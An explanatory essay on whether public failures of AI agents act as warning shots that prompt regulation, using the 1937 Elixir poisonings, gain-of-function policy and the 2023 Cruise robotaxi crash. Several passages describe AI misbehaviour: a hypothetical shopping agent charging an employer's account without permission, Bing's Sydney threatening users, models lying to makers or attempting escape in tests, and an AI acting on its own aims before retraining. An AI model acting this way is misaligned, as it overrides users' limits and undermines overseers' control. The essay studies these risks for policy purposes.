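# Unreliable AI agents as a source of warning shots

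## The argument for letting agents fail in public

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. Companies and private users give agents work ranging from writing software to booking travel. Agents sometimes do this work badly or take actions that nobody allowed. Some people who worry about much more powerful AI think these failures could be useful, because an agent that fails in public today, while it can do only limited damage, may alarm people early enough for governments to pass rules and developers to take more care. If so, research that makes agents more reliable also removes a source of warning.

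People usually make this argument in passing and seldom set it out in full. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), she recalls hearing "we just have to hope for warning shots" more times than she can count, from people on her own side. She rejects that hope, but the reasoning behind it is worth setting out carefully because parts of it are plausible.

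### Agents and their reliability

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts this with agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf. Most agents run a language model in a loop. The model receives the goal, chooses an action such as running a command or filling in a form, reads the result, and chooses again until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit on time or money. Nobody has to check the steps in between. A chatbot's mistakes do most of their harm through people who believe them, but an agent's mistakes have often taken effect before anyone sees them.

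What makes an agent reliable? Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their answer from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill. They split reliability into four parts:

- A consistent agent behaves the same way when it gets the same task several times.
- A robust agent copes when a tool times out, or when one customer writes "end my plan" and another "cancel my subscription".
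- A predictable agent is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, so people know when to check its work.
- A safe agent, in the narrow sense the researchers intend, does limited harm when it fails. Putting a list in the wrong order and wiping a customer database are both failures, but only one of them ruins somebody's week.

An agent can do well on average and still be unreliable. Suppose two agents each handle nine refund requests in ten correctly. One always fails on foreign currencies, so the shop sends those requests to a person. The other fails at random, so the shop cannot tell which refunds are wrong until customers complain. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the second kind of agent may still be a useful assistant where a person approves each step, but unacceptable where it acts alone.

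### What counts as a warning shot

A soldier aims a warning shot to miss, so that a driver approaching a checkpoint stops. In AI safety, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come, and that prompts them to act.

The larger danger is usually loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term for cases where people have no dependable way to steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that its owners struggled to shut down for an afternoon might meet the panel's definition but would fall far short of the safety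 report's. Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe version is, which is one reason people want a warning.

The definition is awkward because whether an event counts as a warning shot depends on how people interpret it. Gwern (2024), in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since an event that frightens one person looks to another like a minor bug with an easy patch. Some writers would therefore count a laboratory test in which a model deceives its testers, while others would require deaths or millions of dollars in losses because they think nothing less will move people who have ignored the evidence so far. Elmore's own example involved no failure. After seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, she concluded that AI beyond the human level would arrive in her lifetime, and within months she had left her job to campaign.

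The phrase has since spread from internet forums to policy work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control presents a framework for tracking warning shots and reporting them to policymakers while there is still time to act. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the phrase in the headline *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026).

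### The argument as a chain

Written out, the argument has five steps and a conclusion:

1. Agents fail while the stakes are still low.
2. Some of the failures become visible, which means that people outside the organisation where they happened learn of them.
3. Those people read the failures as evidence of a larger danger.
4. Support for rules and for caution grows.
5. Governments and developers take measures, and the measures reduce the larger danger.
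6. Therefore reliability research, which prevents the failures, has a hidden cost.

AI agents already fail early, while the stakes are low. An older view in AI safety held that there would be no such warning, because a capable system with harmful aims would behave well until it was strong enough to win. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps part of that view and argues that any usable warning must come from an AI much weaker than the one to fear. Today's agents fit that description, and they are capable enough to do real work but unreliable enough to fail visibly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, and attributes incidents with them partly to immature safety practices.

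If an agent garbles a company's internal accounts, only that company learns from it. The public hears about a failure when a victim complains, an employee talks, a journalist investigates, or the developer chooses or is required to disclose it. Even a dangerous failure may not lead to any of these.

The argument is most appealing at the middle of the chain, where people become frightened and begin to want rules. Governments face what the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 called an "evidence dilemma". According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), they need robust evidence to regulate well, but the technology moves faster than the evidence. A passage quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* (2026) adds that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late for the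 decisions that matter. A public failure would give governments evidence sooner.

A public failure would also persuade people whom reports do not reach. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the observation that people who know about a risk but gain from ignoring it carry on until one event makes the future feel real. Its examples range from a personal pizza habit to the United States after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Elmore, though a critic, explains the appeal well. A shocking event gets past denial and makes AI a higher priority for people who already distrust the industry but care more about other things. Because everyone has seen the same news, people also know that others are worried, so nobody has to be the odd one who brings it up.

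Warning shots help only if the measures they prompt reduce the larger danger, and people who hope for them tend to give this requirement little attention. A law can address the failure that prompted it without reducing that danger. If an agent wastes a customer's savings and the legislature gives customers a right to refunds, they are better off, but loss of control is as likely as before.

### The hidden cost

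Critics within AI safety made a similar argument against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgements of its outputs. They said that RLHF "covers up problems" because a model stops doing things that look bad and people relax, while deeper faults remain. They also said that RLHF brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful. Both criticisms can be made of reliability research, since an agent that seldom deletes the wrong file gives its owners less to worry about and sells better.

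*Will there be warning shots?* is meant to discourage people from waiting for disasters, but it could also support a stronger argument for letting agents fail in public. Unlike air crash investigators, who find out what broke, developers retrain a misbehaving AI until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If reliability work is mostly of this kind, it removes the symptom but leaves the cause, which is then harder to notice.

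Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, answered the critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He doubted that superficial problems push anyone towards deep solutions. Developers denied one quick fix, he argued, will find another or apply the same one later, and researchers who want to study the original problem can still train a model without the fix. He also thought that holding back useful methods lets people go on underestimating AI, so that they face a more abrupt change when they discover their error. He compared withholding fixes to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against new ones. That might serve someone whose only aim is lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm that taxes do.

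The comparison is a strong argument against deliberately keeping agents bad. It is a weaker argument against the milder conclusion that a researcher choosing between two projects should count lost warnings as a drawback of one of them. Christiano's post also did not settle how large the side effects are. One commenter replied that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of that success. Christiano thought RLHF's contribution was modest.

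### Three replies

The simplest reply is that failures hurt people now. Someone whose medical records an agent exposes did not agree to be used as evidence. Elmore, who wants strict limits on AI as much as the people she is criticising, calls hoping for disasters callous. Once a failure has happened, the harm is also certain, while the benefit still depends on every step of the chain succeeding.

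Another reply is that at least one step in the chain will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then holds about one time in six. Critics would put some of the odds much lower. Elmore expects confusion about what caused the event, and Gwern expects people to treat a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as proof that the danger was overblown.

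A third reply accepts the steps of the argument for the sake of discussion but disputes its conclusion, because reliability work may not remove the failures that matter. Rabanser and colleagues don't address whether an agent's goals match what people want, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's intent. If the most informative failures come from agents that competently do something nobody asked for, greater reliability could leave those failures in place while removing ordinary blunders. Improving reliability would then do little hidden harm, and might even help.

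### Mistakes and unauthorised actions

The strength of this last reply depends on the kind of failure. A mistake is a failure in which the agent does its task badly. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, gives a good hypothetical example. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. This is a mistake because the agent had permission to shop but made an absurd purchase.

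An unauthorised action is a step outside the limits the agent was given, often one that helps it finish the task. For example, the same agent might pick the right ingredients, but the user's card fails. The agent then searches the user's files, finds the login for an employer's account, and charges the order there. The groceries arrive on time, so anyone who checked only the delivery would find nothing wrong.

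Investigators can call an action unauthorised without establishing what the agent wanted, which would be hard to do. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, defines a set of things that the operator or the environment permits, and counts any action aimed at something outside that set as out of scope, "regardless of intent". This requires somebody to have set clear limits, and users often don't. If the second card had belonged to the user's household, and the user had never mentioned it, people could reasonably disagree about whether the agent overstepped.

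The two kinds of failure have different implications. The plane ticket to Japan suggests that the tool is not ready, and the obvious remedy is a better tool. The raid on the employer's account suggests that an agent will bypass a restriction that stands between it and its goal, and a more capable agent could bypass more of them. This is much closer to what people mean by loss of control. Reliability research applies most directly to mistakes, but Rabanser and colleagues also include breaches of explicit constraints in their safety category.

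Real cases can be both mistakes and unauthorised actions. If the user had told the shopping agent to ask before spending more than $50, buying the ticket to Japan would have been both, and the user and the developer might well have described it differently.

### What to ask of each case

Six questions connect a particular failure to the argument.

- What failed? The answer should separate the agent's mistakes from its unauthorised actions, and both from the errors of the people who set it up.
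- Who was hurt, and how badly? This is the price of the warning, and often someone other than the developer pays it.
- How did it become known? A failure that came out by luck suggests that others did not come out at all.
- What did people conclude? They may have blamed AI in general, one company, one careless user, or nothing in particular.
- What changed? New rules, withdrawn products and altered practices count for more than expressions of concern, and they count only so far as the failure helped to bring them about.
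- Would a more reliable agent have prevented it? If so, reliability research would have spared the victims and cost everyone else the warning. If not, the warning would have come anyway, and the research had no hidden cost in that case.

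## Why some accidents change the law and others do not

In the autumn of 1937 a medicine for sore throats killed about a hundred people in the United States, and by the following summer the country had a new drug law. COVID-19 killed millions, and some scientists suspect that it began with a laboratory accident. Yet in July 2026, six and a half years after the outbreak, the United States still had no statute to stop the kind of research they suspect caused it. The number of deaths doesn't determine how governments respond, so anyone who hopes that AI failures will bring regulation needs to explain what does.

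### A poisoned medicine and a pending bill

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely for some time as a tablet or powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported in June 1937 that customers in the South wanted a liquid form. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody tested whether it was toxic, because no law required that, and in early September the company began sending out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

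On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard three days later and sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered all but six of the 240 gallons. Those six killed people in 15 states, including many children. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the deaths at 105, while *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*, from USP, the body that sets American standards for medicines, puts them at 107.

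The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. It did not, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. Ballentine writes that the FDA would have had no power to recover the product if Massengill had called it a "solution". The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* credits the recovery with saving as many as 4,000 lives.

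Reformers had been trying to close this gap for years. A bill to replace the 1906 law reached Congress in 1933, and committees held hearings on successive versions each year through 1935. FDA officials put together an exhibition of harmful products that the law allowed, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic that contained radium. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, recounts that a reporter named the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". The bill still stalled, although its supporters and opponents had settled most of their differences by 1937.

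After the poisonings, Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, told the public that his agency had to act on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He listed other drugs that had killed or blinded people and said that more would follow until Congress passed a proper law. Congress then added a section to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that made manufacturers prove a new drug safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa.

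In the simple version of such stories that scholars of regulation often tell, a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, calls this the "tragedy narrative". The narrative leaves out the five years of work on the bill, and it doesn't explain why no law followed when dinitrophenol, another new drug on Campbell's list, killed and blinded people some years earlier. The 1937 poisonings sped up and strengthened the bill, but nobody can know whether a weaker version would have passed without them.

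### COVID-19 and research on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or another organism to see which changes give it new abilities. The controversial experiments make a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch. Defenders say this helps the world prepare for natural outbreaks, and critics fear that such a pathogen will escape. The argument is older than the pandemic. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson traces it to experiments on H5N1 bird flu in 2011. The US government issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017.

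Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the answer should hardly have mattered, because even a remote chance that laboratory research had killed millions was reason enough to ban the riskiest work. Few people do this work, and in their view it has produced almost no benefit. They wrote in August 2025 that it had instead continued around the world largely without restriction, and that the subject had become more partisan.

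That account is now out of date for the United States. The Biden administration tightened oversight in 2024, though Wain-Hobson thought the result weak. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, announced that it would stop taking applications for dangerous gain-of-function work. The full rules followed on 20 July 2026 in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

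Under this policy, federal agencies may not fund work that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously damage society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that come close to meeting these criteria. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

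But these are conditions on federal money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, will take an act of Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) describes one attempt, a bill to create a federal board to oversee risky research. The committee approved it by 8 votes to 1 in the previous Congress, but the full Senate never voted on it. The committee approved it again in July 2025, by 11 to 2. The *Rand Paul* page of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker lists no later step.

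Scientists gave the 2026 policy a mixed reception. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who want tighter rules fear that its vague wording will cause confusion. Infectious disease specialists in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that it will leave the country less ready for outbreaks. The policy also may not last, because a later administration can rewrite it without asking Congress, as this one did with the 2024 policy.

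### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for this kind of difference. In his account, governments face more problems than they can attend to, and a problem gets their attention when a shocking event or a striking statistic makes it hard to ignore. Meanwhile, specialists work on proposals, often for years before any politician wants them. Politics changes independently, with elections, public moods and interest groups. Sometimes a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window is usually short, and someone has to use it. Kingdon called people who keep a proposal ready and tie it to the problem of the moment "policy entrepreneurs".

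In 1937 all the conditions for changing the law were in place. The deaths showed exactly what the law lacked, and Congress already had a bill to which it could add the missing section. The president favoured reform, as did a new generation of campaigning journalists and consumer groups. Campbell linked the deaths to the gap in the law within weeks.

COVID-19 got far more attention, but people did not agree on what the problem was. Those who blamed a laboratory wanted stricter controls on laboratories, which were not an obvious place to start for those who blamed an animal virus. Both groups also had vaccines, masks and school closures to argue about first. There was no agreed proposal either, since experts were still disputing in 2026 which research should count as dangerous. Campaigners also appear to have been scarce, though the only evidence here is a forum thread. In a discussion under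 Soares's 2022 post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, one reader asked whether anybody was building public support for pandemic preparedness. Another knew of nobody who was doing so seriously, and the one group that was mentioned had put its work on hold.

The politics finally changed in 2025. The virus's origin was still unresolved, but a new administration took office with people who already wanted restrictions. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents the policy as keeping a pledge from the confirmation hearing. The administration then used powers that do not require Congress. A disaster can therefore matter years later by giving a future government reasons to act, though anyone who counts on this must be able to wait.

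Kingdon's theory is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because a window that nobody used is hard to tell from no window. It does fit the events of 1962, which resembled those of 1938. A drug bill had again stalled in Congress when the world learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. Congress passed the bill even though the 1938 law had largely protected Americans from the drug.

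### Failures that look harmless

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In some conversations it took on a persona called Sydney and threatened the people it was talking to. Gwern's essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* is largely about how people responded. The Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Users shared the threats as jokes and set them to music. By August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY".

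Gwern thinks early warnings will usually go this way. If an AI does serious harm, people call it a disaster, so only failed attempts get called warnings, and failed attempts look clumsy. A small child who threatens to kill you is amusing because the child can't do it and nearly all children grow into decent adults, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about how AI will turn out. Gwern also finds the idea of a warning shot circular, because people who promise to worry after one are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

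One way out of the circle is to ask people beforehand what would change their minds. A study that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock worked on asked this of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise it to 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25 per cent if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. These answers support Gwern's pessimism about changing minds on the largest danger. They are weaker evidence about regulation, because a person could put the chance of human extinction at 0.25 per cent and still want strict rules for a product that had killed 100,000 people.

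The near miss at Three Mile Island transformed the American nuclear industry. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down. It released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Regulators tightened their rules, utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and the United States approved no new commercial ones until 2012. One reason for the strong reaction may be that *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier, so people already knew what to fear.

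### An audience that knows what it is seeing

Elmore's main argument against relying on warning shots is about this kind of preparation. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would fall if the patients died. Several thousand die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and each hospital's lawyers prefer whichever explanation protects their client. A bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story start debating end-of-life care. The next such event causes less alarm because people think they have heard it before.

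She says she reacted so strongly to ChatGPT because she had spent years working out what a talking computer would mean. She compares her beliefs to a row of dominoes that needed only a push. Without that preparation, a shocking event changes one belief and leaves the rest as they were. She therefore wants campaigners to teach people a general view of the danger, since a specific scenario will probably differ from what happens. She expects the benefit of a warning to be proportional to the work people have done before it.

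The Elixir case suggests that this is too demanding. Parents in 1937 needed no theory of drug regulation to understand that a medicine had poisoned their children. Only a few officials and legislators needed preparation, and they had it. Where the cause is obvious and the remedy is familiar, a small group with a draft law may be enough. Elmore's hospital story is a harder case because its cause is hidden. An AI agent that deletes a company's data in front of the owner is closer to the poisonous medicine, at least as evidence that agents make mistakes. But most of the public would need the preparation she describes to see the same event as a sign that people could lose control of AI.

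Some who share her worries think she understates how much timing matters. If attention comes in bursts, campaigners should spend the quiet periods on different work, such as drafting bills and getting to know the officials who will want one when attention returns.

### The wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares expect even a clear warning to change little. They recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the response was what Yudkowsky and Soares call "a collective shrug". People could dismiss each case by saying that the model did it only occasionally, or in an artificial setting, or was perhaps playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the damage AI does will grow in proportion to its ability, so they don't expect an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence,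 meaning AI far beyond human ability, to destroy a tenth of the planet.

They also worry that people will draw the wrong conclusion from a real disaster and treat it as a reason to build more powerful AI. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers could respond that the problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers could say that a smarter model would have noticed.

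Their supplement also contains the best answer to this pessimism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some members of the US government already wanted to do so and saw an opportunity. Politicians who already wanted to stop the race to superintelligence could similarly use a small disaster with a much less capable AI. The supplement presents this as a precedent for a strong response, not as a model of good judgement. It also shows that a response may depend very little on what actually happened. A regulator, a campaigner or a company with a defensive product to sell can choose the lesson if they have a plan when the shock comes.

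### Getting used to failure

Repeated failures can also weaken each other as warnings. Gwern borrows the idea of "normalization of deviance" from the study of industrial accidents. For example, a crew skips a safety check and nothing happens. They hesitate less the next time, and after a year skipping it is routine. This is why investigators of a major accident usually find many earlier warnings.

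Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to news about AI. They argue that the first escape attempt will make headlines, a more competent one will get less attention because the story is no longer new, and a successful one will come too late to serve as a warning. If they are right, frequent small agent failures are worse than useless as warnings, because the public and engineers learn to tolerate them.

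Small failures can also add up to a case for reform. Dangerous drugs and cosmetics hurt Americans for years without moving Congress, but FDA officials were collecting examples, so when the Elixir killed people, Campbell could present it as the latest of many. Similarly, after Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded an institute whose members inspected one another's plants. The accident produced no international treaty, but when a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, plant operators around the world copied the institute. Both responses depended on someone keeping records. If a system's owner fixes a failure without recording it, the failure can still make people complacent, but it can't be used in a later case for reform.

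### The case for expecting a strong reaction

Others in AI safety think that a large enough disaster would lead to severe restrictions on AI research, and that the response to COVID-19 is a poor guide. Most people see a pandemic as a natural event made worse by dull institutional failures, whereas an industrial accident has a culprit. If a large technology company's agent killed many people, politicians would compete to condemn a business that much of the public already dislikes. They could at least impose the sort of approval process that drug companies go through. Restricting research is also easier to vote for than preparing for a pandemic, because preparation takes public money, while the growth lost to a restriction doesn't appear in any budget.

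This argument works best for a disaster that is large, sudden and plainly the fault of one company. Its proponents tend to concede that such an event is unlikely, since an AI capable of it might well be capable of something worse. Small failures are much more likely, but they give politicians weaker grounds for acting. A strong reaction can also fail to address the problem. A government might stop the public from buying powerful chips while the big laboratories carried on, or drive the research to a country with weaker rules.

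By 2026 the discussion had moved towards preparing for smaller and more ambiguous events. Developers replace their models often, so an AI with aims of its own might act on them early and clumsily because it expected to be retrained. It might also be brilliant at code but poor at judging what it could get away with. Such an event might supply the evidence some people are waiting for. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that much more significant action may be warranted if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

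That promise is conditional, but it doesn't specify a threshold. Some who favour preparation would like governments and companies to state their thresholds now, before anyone knows whose product will cross them. Preparation also carries a risk, because people who are waiting for a warning are tempted to see one in every ambiguous incident. If they exaggerate, the public may learn to ignore them.

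### What a successful warning needs

The history and arguments above suggest conditions that make an event more likely to change the law. An event need not meet all of them, but each one it misses lowers its chances.

- **It comes in time.** People must still be able to prevent the larger danger, and must not be so busy with the immediate damage that they have no attention for anything else.
- **People feel it.** In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The attack damaged no equipment, but the company stopped its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved.
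- **It is sudden and surprising.** Armed drones have spread step by step, and no single step has shocked the world.
- **People quickly blame AI for it.** What counts politically is the cause they believe in, which may not be the real one.
- **It makes them want restraint.** An AI-assisted cyberattack may instead persuade them to buy AI for defence.
- **Somebody has a remedy ready, and an institution can adopt it.** After Chernobyl, governments agreed two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts, the lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member. The accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 received the same top severity rating and led only to a voluntary plan.

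The Elixir met every condition. COVID-19 was sudden and everybody felt it, but people never agreed on whom to blame or what to do. Surprise and preparation are also somewhat in tension, because campaigners who describe a danger in advance help people recognise it but make it less of a shock when it arrives.

If a new rule follows an accident involving an AI agent, that is weak evidence that the accident caused the rule, since it may have been coming anyway. It helps to check who had already proposed the rule, and what they could do after the accident that they couldn't do before.

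| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Officials act quickly when one company is plainly responsible, even if the harm is small, and slowly when people dispute the cause. | Firm action while the cause is still in dispute, or none after a clear case |
| Officials first use powers they already have. A new statute follows only if someone had already drafted one. | A legislature writes and passes a law from scratch within months |
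| A failure that hurts nobody ends in jokes and a patch. | Binding rules after a near miss |
| The remedy fits the particular failure and leaves the risk of losing control of AI as it was, or the failure becomes an argument for more AI. | Limits on capable agents in general |
| An incident strengthens the views people already hold. | Many people who were not worried about AI become worried |
| Each new failure of the same kind attracts less attention than the last. | Attention holds up, or officials cite the earlier failures as a pattern |

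## The Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023

Robotaxis were failing in public before most companies had tried a software agent, so their history shows how officials respond after an autonomous system hurts someone. A robotaxi is an agent only in a loose sense, because it controls steering and brakes instead of a browser or a terminal, but it acts without anyone approving each step first. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), to expand its driverless taxi service in San Francisco. Less than two months later, one of its cars dragged a woman along a city street.

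### What the software misjudged

Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to these reports, the woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a "Do Not Walk" signal at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, and paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Nissan's driver fled.

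Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at that instant, but it started half a second later. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, but its planning did not account for the chance that they would collide.

The dragging is harder to excuse, because an attentive driver who felt the impact would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The software went wrong in several steps:

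1. As the woman tumbled, the software lost its steady track of her. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could pick up only a raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane.
2. The collision system therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and classified the collision as a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic.
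4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.
5. The car set off again less than two seconds after hitting her and reached 7.7 mph. Its left camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified them as a person's.

The car stopped after 20 feet because one rear wheel, spinning against the pedestrian's leg, was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Luu's detailed notes on the investigation, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Firefighters freed her with heavy rescue tools. She survived with serious injuries, and Cruise paid her $8 million in a settlement, as SFist's *Cruise fined $112,500 by CPUC over pedestrian dragging incident* (2024)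 reports.

This was a mistake, not an unauthorised action, since the car was carrying out a safety procedure in the wrong situation. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to expose the fault before it hurt somebody, although engineers might have found it in simulation if they had thought to look.

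### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. By then, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his head of communications had considered giving journalists the full video or changing the company's press statement, but decided against both. They were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

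Cruise planned to play the officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The engineer who played it had a poor internet connection, the picture froze, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) later wrote in its order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish which version the DMV had seen, but concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the whole video.

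Cruise gave other regulators incomplete accounts too. A Cruise employee called the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, and said the car had stopped immediately. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Nobody had told the paralegal who prepared them to mention the dragging.

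The video did play properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, whose officials asked about the dragging. The DMV eventually heard about it from another agency, and Forbes published the story on 6 October. If the agencies hadn't talked to each other, the DMV might have gone on thinking the car had simply stopped.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had meant to mislead anyone. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm had documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False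 Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

### Why the DMV could act in three weeks

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its existing regulations let it suspend a permit at once if it found an unreasonable risk to the public, so it did not have to wait for a policy window or a new law. The FDA could not act on danger alone in 1937 and had needed a misleading label. After the suspension, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problem. It could demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force meanwhile.

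People also didn't need to know anything about machine learning to understand the harm done when the car drove on with a woman underneath it.

Cruise's lack of candour probably mattered as well. The DMV had known since 3 October that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, and had let the fleet keep running. It based its suspension order on the car's second movement and Cruise's failure to disclose it. The DMV learned of both together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed it on the failure to disclose.

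However, a licensing authority may not act on warnings. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2023) published the city's request that the CPUC reconsider Cruise's August expansion. The city pointed out that driverless cars had already driven over fire hoses, entered emergency scenes or otherwise got in the way of first responders more than 50 times. The CPUC knew this and approved the expansion without new safety conditions, so dozens of small failures had less effect than one serious injury did.

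### The price Cruise paid

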